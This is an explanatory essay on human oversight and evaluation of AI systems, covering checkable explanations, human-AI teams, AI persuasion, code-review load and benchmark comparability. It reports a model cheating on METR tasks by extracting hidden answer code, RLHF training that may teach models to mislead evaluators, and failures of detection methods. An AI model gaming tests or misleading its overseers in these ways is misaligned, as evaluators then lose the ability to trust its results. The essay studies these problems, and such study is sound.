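In their main example, an AI reports whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only yes or no, the person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can trace the line and solve the maze herself only if the line runs through a wall. Like the exam timetable, the drawn path is a certificate that can show that a solution exists, but not that there is none. If the line runs through a wall, that path is wrong, but another may exist.

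Checkable explanations can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly alone and an AI that gets only 10% right, but whose explanations always let her tell whether it is right. She accepts the correct answers and classifies the other 90% of the images herself. If those images are no harder for her than the rest, her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Someone who is right half the time alone would improve to 55%.

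A small change to the question can remove the benefit of showing a path through the maze. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest. A path to that exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. But the person would also have to trust that each path was the shortest, which they can't confirm by following it.

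The same style of explanation can help people check an AI's answer in one task and fail in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can highlight "Ulm" in a passage from a trusted source, which is enough to confirm the answer. An AI that labels a film review as positive can highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read the whole review to check the label.

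Most explanations in experiments show feature importance, meaning which parts of the input counted most. A lending tool's explanation might show that income and past arrears counted most. The loan officer then knows something about how the tool works, but not whether this applicant will repay, because a prediction can be right or wrong whether or not the reasons behind it are sensible. An absurd reason is more helpful. If a lung cancer tool highlights a smudge outside the lung, the radiologist knows to disregard its diagnosis, but she then has to read the scan from scratch and has saved no time.

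Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from 25 papers and note whether each explanation allowed people to check the recommendation. Grouped by type of explanation, their list looks like this:

| Type of explanation | Comparisons | Allowed checking | Complementary performance attributable to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image maps or similar examples | 3 | 0 | 0 |
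| Written reasons | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted path | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In three of the 24 comparisons without a checkable explanation, the human-AI team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. But teams that saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence did too, so the explanation may have added nothing. Written reasons helped in some studies but not in others, which supports the view that the type of explanation matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer.

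The split is clear, but it comes from a reading of existing studies. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations let people check the AI's answer, and the tasks differ in other ways. Trivia questions and mazes have settled answers, whereas nobody can know at a bail hearing whether the defendant will reoffend. A controlled test would keep the task and the advice the same and change only whether the explanation let people check the advice.

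More recent work suggests that explanations can partly help people tell when the AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when the AI was unreliable. It also reports that people who see a flawed explanation for a correct decision mostly try to reconcile the two, but become more suspicious if a visual explanation and a written one conflict. However, research summarised in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that explanations contrasting the AI's answer with an alternative reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

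### Do people and AI decide better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which MIT Sloan (2024) called the first large-scale meta-analysis on this question. It statistically pools 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, each of which had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers converted each effect to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

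People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Some of this loss may be an artefact, because using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline tends to overstate it. The loss was 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, as they do in most high-impact decisions. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination gained 0.19, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

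The results also depended on who was better at the task. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

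Simple arithmetic also makes a reviewer less useful as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer of yes-or-no recommendations overrules 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. For 1,000 cases, the results are:

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors the reviewer corrects | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

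The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but with the best AI she changes six right answers to wrong ones for every error she corrects. Real reviewers may overrule the AI less often once they learn that it is good. Accuracy also weights all errors equally, which a hospital should not do. When the AI is 90% accurate, correcting 40 missed bleeds could easily be worth 45 unnecessary urgent readings.

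In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. This fits Fok and Weld's theory if few of the explanations were checkable, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not sort them that way. The experiments they analyzed also predate today's models. If AI has since overtaken people at many of these tasks and the pattern still holds, giving people the final say would lead to more losses, but only new trials could show whether it does hold. *AI Knows Best?* notes that human-AI teams that beat people working alone often fail to beat the AI alone.

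Over-reliance on an AI is also hard to define. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the AI predicts that both will repay, and only one does. If we judge by outcomes, an officer who accepted both predictions over-relied on the AI in one case and relied on it correctly in the other, although she had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge her strategy. They consider her reliance appropriate if she follows the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. This standard is close to the definition of warranted trust, and it allows a reviewer to treat different outputs differently. If an AI seldom raises false alarms but more often misses real problems, she can accept its alarms and concentrate on checking the cases it passed.

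### Why persuasion is not verification

A reviewer can find a recommendation convincing without checking it. A check tends to give different results for right and wrong answers, but a wrong answer can be as persuasive as a right one. If a caseworker accepts 95% of right recommendations and 95% of wrong ones, her approval does not indicate which are right.

AI systems are now very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points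 more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experimental conditions, the average number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

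These participants were discussing politics, and nobody had asked them to check anything. Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. A radiologist with the scan in front of her has much more evidence to judge by. But a caseworker who reads the AI's fluent explanation without opening the file is in a similar position to the participants, and she may have to decide the claim that afternoon, before the effect starts to fade.

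Training can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and train the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. If the raters cannot spot certain errors, they reward those errors along with the right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported that evaluators with limited time accepted more of the model's wrong answers after such training, even though the model was little or no better at the tasks.

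That experiment is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found serious bugs in the part that used questions about stories. The program that scored answers during training was never given the stories, and the model was given such short extracts that about 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they fixed these problems in one setting and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, as they accept, but the original experiment is poor evidence of how large that risk is in ordinary training.

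### The cost of checking

Even a reviewer who could spot every error would need time to look for them. If a radiologist at the invented hospital read all 19,810 scans in the routine pile straight away, at five minutes each, she would spend about 1,650 hours a year and find at most 10 urgent cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes over-reliance as often a rational trade-off between effort and benefit, and a radiologist who skims the routine pile may be making that trade-off. Having people decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, but then they do all the work the AI was supposed to save.

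Software companies have already run into this problem on a large scale. Programmers submit code changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled in ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

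After the change, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

The share of changes the company had to undo did not increase. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. It therefore doesn't establish that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or that AI reviewers replaced it successfully. Hospitals also can't undo a delayed diagnosis the way a software company can undo a bad change.

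Surveys suggest that this company is not unusual. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% of reviewers called low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers a major problem. Some teams have abandoned human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the company StrongDM tells its coding agents that humans must not review the code.

### Rules that require a human

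Governments often rely on a human reviewer to make an algorithm acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and finds three approaches. Some policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection.

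An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve each one with a click. Giving officials real discretion may not help much either. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions often departed from algorithmic advice, but they did so by detaining defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. None of the policies defines meaningful input. Some recommend explanations, which can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Some warn officials not to depend on the algorithm, but people still defer to automated advice after training and explicit instructions to verify it.

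Green's second criticism is that such rules give the public a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and shift the blame for errors from the leaders who adopted the system to the front-line staff who were supposed to catch them. He would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The US memorandum M-25-21 partly addresses these concerns by keeping a use in its high-impact category even if an agency adds a human reviewer.

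Green's claim that people are bad at overruling algorithms is probably too broad. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people contributed a lot when they were better at the task than the AI. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. His demand for evidence that human review works is more convincing, because whether reviewers improve decisions depends on the task, the AI and the time they have. An agency should therefore measure whether they do before counting their review as a safeguard.

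### Can another AI help the checker?

If people lack the time or skill to check an output, another AI might help. A critique model reads an answer and points out possible errors. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Developers can also train a model for legibility by rewarding answers that a less capable checker can follow.

Suppose an AI system has refused a benefits claim because the claimant's income in March was above a limit of £1,500, and her file runs to 60 pages. The caseworker could have two copies of a model debate whether her income was above the limit, with one assigned to argue that it was and the other that it wasn't. Both can read the whole file. Each writes a short argument with quotations from the file, and a simple program confirms that the quotations are genuine. Each then replies to the other, and the caseworker decides.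 Developers who use debate for training would also reward the copy the caseworker sides with.

Suppose the first copy quotes a bank statement showing £1,900 from the claimant's employer. The second replies that £700 of this was back pay for January and quotes a payslip, which would leave £1,200 for March. The caseworker now has to check one payslip and the rule on back pay instead of 60 pages. The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can point to the flaw.

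Fok and Weld's theory suggests that debate should help when it narrows the dispute to something the person can check, such as a payslip. If two models disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a bleed, a person who can't read scans has only two persuasive arguments to go on. Both models can make as many claims as they like, so neither starts with the advantage in volume that the AI had over human debaters. But if judges notice false claims as rarely as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did, the model that makes more claims could still win.

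The evidence for these methods is mixed. Chandna and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which the judges could not read the whole story but had several other sources of information to help them assess the arguments. They contrast this with the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the scoring program had only the question, the possible answers and one model's argument, so it could do little more than reward arguments that sounded good. Fok and Weld list two studies where the AI's reasons were interactive and people did better on multiple-choice questions. A study that gave people written reasons for answers about long documents found no such gain.

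At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers covered most pull requests in ordinary use, and the share that the company had to undo did not rise. But nobody measured how many errors the AI reviewers missed, or how many of those a person would have caught. In *Level Up!*, developers reported that AI review improved quality and speed, yet those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with their reviews. One possible reason is that a critique model, like the hypothetical filter, raises false alarms, so someone has to check the criticism as well as the answer.

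### What else explanations are for

Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases and accept that explanations have other uses, such as debugging. A radiologist gains little from learning that a tool based one diagnosis on a smudge outside the lung, but a developer who sees the same mistake in 300 scans can correct the training data and prevent it in thousands of future cases. Auditors can use explanations to look for the same kind of fault, and researchers may learn something new about a disease from a model that diagnoses it better than they can.

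Developers can also look for signs of error in a model's internal activity, but this can fail. Wen and colleagues found that a detection method that works extremely well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did no better than chance at detecting the misleading answers in their own experiment. The doubts about that experiment also apply to this result.

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should rely more on validation when a system is too complex to explain at reasonable cost. They warn that misleading explanations can make people trust advice without verifying it. They still want developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefits for fairness, accountability and human oversight are significant.

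Explanations are also useful for appeals, partly because the person affected may know things that the official doesn't. A caseworker who sees £1,900 on a bank statement may have no reason to question it, but the claimant knows that £700 of it was back pay. A claimant who is given the explanation may therefore be able to check it even when the official cannot.

Respect for the individual is another argument for explaining decisions, and it would hold even if explanations never corrected an error. Green describes the principle that government decisions should respond to the individual's circumstances. He also notes that automated decisions threaten due process, because people often receive no notice of them and have no meaningful way to inspect or challenge them. A claimant who receives reasons can at least see which of her circumstances the agency considered.

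Fok and Weld point out that, for an isolated decision, an explanation need not be faithful, meaning that it need not describe how the AI really reached its answer. A clear path through the maze proves that there is a way out, however the AI found it. Debugging and appeals do require faithful explanations. A developer who relies on an unfaithful one may try to fix a fault that the model doesn't have, and a claimant may base her appeal on a figure that played no part in the refusal. Rudin's case for models that are interpretable from the start is therefore stronger for these uses than for helping a busy reviewer catch a wrong answer.

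## What makes the results of two AI systems comparable?

A hospital choosing between two triage tools, or between a tool and its own doctors, needs results it can compare. The percentages in two suppliers' brochures may measure different things. Scientists who measure lengths and weights have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers. They first ask whether two results share a reference, and then whether the difference between them is larger than the measurement uncertainty.

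### Comparable and compatible

Two measurement results are comparable if they concern quantities of the same kind and trace back to the same reference, according to *metrological comparability of measurement results* by JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement). In JCGM's example, the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London are comparable as long as both trace back to the metre, even though one is about a thousand times the other.

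JCGM's *metrological traceability* requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which contributes to the uncertainty of the result. For example, an inspector might calibrate a shop's scale with a brass weight that a laboratory has calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a national standard. JCGM warns that even a complete chain doesn't guarantee that the result is precise enough for its purpose or free of mistakes.

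Two comparable results may still be too close to tell apart. Metrologists call results for the same quantity compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the uncertainty of their difference, according to IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results*, from the international chemistry union. In symbols:

|x₁ − x₂| < k × u(x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, u is the standard uncertainty of their difference, and k is a chosen multiple, often 2. Suppose one laboratory weighs a gold bar at 1,000.2 grams and another at 1,000.5 grams, with standard uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2 grams. If their errors are unrelated, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22 grams. The results differ by 0.3 grams, which is less than 2 × 0.22, so they are compatible. If they were incompatible, either a laboratory had made a mistake, perhaps by understating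 its uncertainty, or the bar had changed. When the errors in two results tend to be in the same direction, the uncertainty of the difference is smaller, which matters whenever two AI systems read the same cases.

Much of this also applies to AI. JCGM allows a measurement procedure to serve as the reference, and a fixed set of cases with agreed answers and a fixed scoring rule can serve a similar purpose for AI systems.

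Diagnostic skill has no unit that is the same everywhere, as a metre is, so scoring 80% on one hospital's scans may take more skill than scoring 80% on another's. Nor can anyone calibrate a new benchmark against an older one, and the older one against a national standard, with a known uncertainty at each step. *AI Measurement Science* observes that people use benchmarks as measuring instruments although their designers often had no formal notion of validity, reliability or calibration.

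A few AI scores can be converted into one another. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) compares two programs that compute it for a model called Llama-2-7B. One averages the model's total error over tokens, the word fragments a model reads, and gives 5.47. The other averages the same total over whole words and gives 8.79. Anyone who knows how many tokens and words the text contains can convert one figure into the other. Accuracy on head scans cannot be converted into accuracy on chest scans in this way.

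Exam designers have the nearest thing to a common scale. In item response theory, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. In the version that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes for language models, the chance of a right answer is:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The constant c is the chance of guessing correctly, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with four options, c is 25%, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. Because the formula separates ability from difficulty, it can place models that answered different questions on one scale if enough shared questions or models link the two sets. The scale still depends on which models and questions the researchers used to fit it.

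Scoring two systems on a common scale also doesn't establish what the test measures. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of claims about mathematical reasoning that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems. They also point out that many evaluations lack a human baseline. Without one, a hospital can't tell whether a tool that scores 95% is better than its current practice.

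### What has to match

Government bodies from nine countries and the EU have agreed on guidance for automated tests of language models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It builds on AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting such tests that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's guidance separates how a system produces its outputs from how evaluators score them. Under this guidance, evaluators should always score every system the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do.

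| What to match or record | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Cases | One hospital's scans may be harder to read than another's. |
| Reference | One panel may call a scan urgent when another would not. |
| Scoring rule | One scorer may accept a partly right answer that another rejects. |
| Tools and prompts | One system may see the patient's history while the other sees only the scan. |
| Number of attempts | One system may get five tries and the other only one. |
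| Cost | One system may win by spending a hundred times as much on each case. |
| Operating threshold | One tool may miss fewer urgent scans only because its users set it to flag more of everything. |

The number of attempts a system is allowed can greatly affect its score. A system that solves a task on 40% of independent tries will solve it at least once in five tries 92% of the time. The higher figure is useful to a programmer whose tests can identify the working version, but a radiologist with five conflicting readings of one scan would still have to work out which was right.

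Letting each system have its own prompts can also make a comparison unfair. A supplier could spend weeks adjusting its tool on the test scans, run a rival's tool with the default settings, and win without having the better tool. The network therefore tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report scores on another set they have not seen. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls failure to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

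Differences in testing software alone can greatly change a model's score. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older model for which people reported both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because they ran the test with different software. Such programs can differ in details as small as whether they read the letter the model picks or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option.

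### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported two scores for the model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize had used a different harness for each score. The harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers.

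The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

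| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in effort setting as well as harness. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points on the max setting and 45 on the high setting. The higher headline score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

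In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how a harness could matter so much. It reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Sol then had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes, and the harness dropped the oldest of these once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize justifies the Standard harness by saying that only a shared interface gives a consistent comparison between companies.

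Both harnesses are useful. The Standard scores show which model copes best with the same limited help, while a customer buying a finished product should want to know how it performs as sold. It is a mistake, though, to compare one system's score on one harness with another system's score on the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done this too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

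Comparing products also requires running each one with its best harness. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Comparing that 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% could greatly exaggerate the difference between the two products.

Comparisons between AI systems and people also require equal conditions. ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code while it played, and the model built maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize warned that these conditions differed from those in its tests on people, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Likewise, a hospital comparing an AI system with its doctors will underestimate the doctors if it gives them only the medical image, when they normally have the patient's notes as well.

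### Scoring an attempt that cheated

Two evaluators can use the same model, tasks and harness and still get very different results if they define success differently. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. But the model cheated on some tasks, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

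METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the attempts that cheated, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting cheating as success put the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

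Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule for someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because a model that finds the answer key has not done the work and won't find a key in real use. The rule is less suitable for estimating what the model could do. Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the shortcut had been closed, so 11.3 hours could be too low. It could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

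Applying one rule to every model doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. If a second model had the same skills but cheated less, it would get a longer horizon under METR's usual rule. Readers would then mistake a difference in how often the models cheated for a difference in ability. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators should therefore report the rate of detected cheating along with the score.

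### Recording how a score came about

People can spot such mismatches only if the evaluator recorded the test conditions, and most published results omit many of them. Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever, a common reporting format, to fix this. Each record covers one test run and states where the result came from, whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, which model was tested, how the evaluator got access to it, which settings and metric were used, and whether a high score is good or bad. For example, a score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxic language but poor if it measures working code. Evaluators can attach a second file with the model's output and score for each question.

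By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 formats. In 98% of the results, nobody had recorded which platform ran the model, although the same model can give different outputs on different platforms. On average across the formats, only 23% of records included the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's outputs.

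The files with individual answers let the researchers find problems that a total score would have hidden. They reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared each score with the published one. They could not compare the results on one benchmark because the data had been reordered, so the same instructions selected different examples. On another, one model's official outputs were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but nonzero score.

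Published scores can also change later. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the new figure reflected a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Every Eval Ever makes such changes visible by keeping accepted records unchanged and adding corrections separately. But the format depends on people supplying the details, and it accepts incomplete records to avoid losing most existing results. A record can therefore follow the format and still lack the information needed for a fair comparison.

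NIST is trying to meet several of the conditions for comparability at once by running the tests itself. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes a service in which outsiders contribute datasets that model developers never see. Developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST scores them all on the same data with the same metrics, then publishes the results with their uncertainty. Because the data is kept secret, a model can't score well by having seen the answers in training.

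AITE began with three tests and results from only one model, so it did not yet offer a comparison between systems. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and caution against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. A hospital would currently learn little from AITE about a triage tool. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST has also drafted a method for organisations to build their own assessments. A hospital's own test would suit its patients better, but the hospital could not compare its results with those of another hospital that had built a different test.

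### These questions or questions like them

Even when two systems take the same test under the same conditions, people can draw two different conclusions from their scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates conclusions about benchmark accuracy from conclusions about generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

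If a system answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ on any one run, its benchmark accuracy over n questions is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. Generalized accuracy is the average of this probability over the whole population of similar questions, of which the n questions are a sample.

Suppose a system always answers the same 70 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and misses the rest. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, however many times the test is run. But on a new set of 100 similar questions, it might answer 65 or 75 correctly. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, its 70% score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 61% to 79%. Most language models also vary from run to run on the same question, so their benchmark accuracy is uncertain too. Evaluators can reduce this run-to-run uncertainty by repeating each question,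 but they need more questions to reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen.

Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the scores by √n to get their margin of error, without specifying which accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on similar questions in general. The invented hospital knows how its tool performed on last year's 200 urgent scans, but it is choosing a tool for next year's scans. It therefore needs the wider interval, which still assumes that next year's scans will be similar to last year's.

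AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields. In its simplest form, the model treats the chance pᵢⱼ that system j answers question i correctly as the result of the system's ability θⱼ and the question's difficulty bᵢ:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ − bᵢ, where bᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each system but treats the difficulties as random draws from a population. A system with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly and a 60% chance on one that is a point harder. Its generalized accuracy is its average chance over all difficulties. If σ is 1.5, that average is about 73%, because hard questions lower the chance of success by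 more than easy ones raise it.

Keller and colleagues fitted models of this kind to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages, but their intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, such as how difficulties are distributed, so evaluators have to check whether those assumptions fit.

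The estimated difficulties can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The method also shows whether a system fails consistently, which average scores can hide. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Their results varied more across the table problems than across the logic problems, but were more consistent when the same table problem was repeated.

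Similar statistical models can include the harness, or scaffold, as another source of variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits such a model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. The statistical model includes a term for how well each AI model suits each scaffold on each benchmark, since this can change the ranking even if the AI models' average abilities stay the same. Batzner and colleagues found an example in published results on CORE-Bench Hard, where replacing one scaffold with another raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. If a leaderboard uses only one scaffold, adding more tasks can't show whether its ranking would hold with a different one.

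### The invented tool against the doctors

Suppose the invented hospital's doctors sorted last year's scans without seeing the tool's labels. The tool missed 10 of the 200 urgent scans, and the doctors missed 16, including 4 that the tool also missed.

| | Doctors caught it | Doctors missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool caught it | 178 | 12 | 190 |
| Tool missed it | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

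The tool's miss rate was 5% and the doctors' was 8%. To test whether the difference could be chance, the hospital can use the exact version of McNemar's test. This ignores the 182 scans on which both were right or both were wrong, since they don't favour either side. Of the other 18, called discordant pairs, the tool alone was wrong on 6 and the doctors alone were wrong on 12. If the tool and the doctors were equally good, each of these errors would be equally likely to be the tool's or the doctors', like a coin toss. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 18 tosses is about 12%. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the doctors' favour gives a p-value of about 0.24, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time between equally good readers.

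In metrology, the two results are called compatible because they differ by 3 percentage points, which is less than twice the standard uncertainty of the difference (about 2.1 points). If the tool and the doctors had read separate sets of 200 scans, that uncertainty would have been about 2.5 points. It is lower here because they read the same scans, some of which are hard for both, so their errors tend to occur together.

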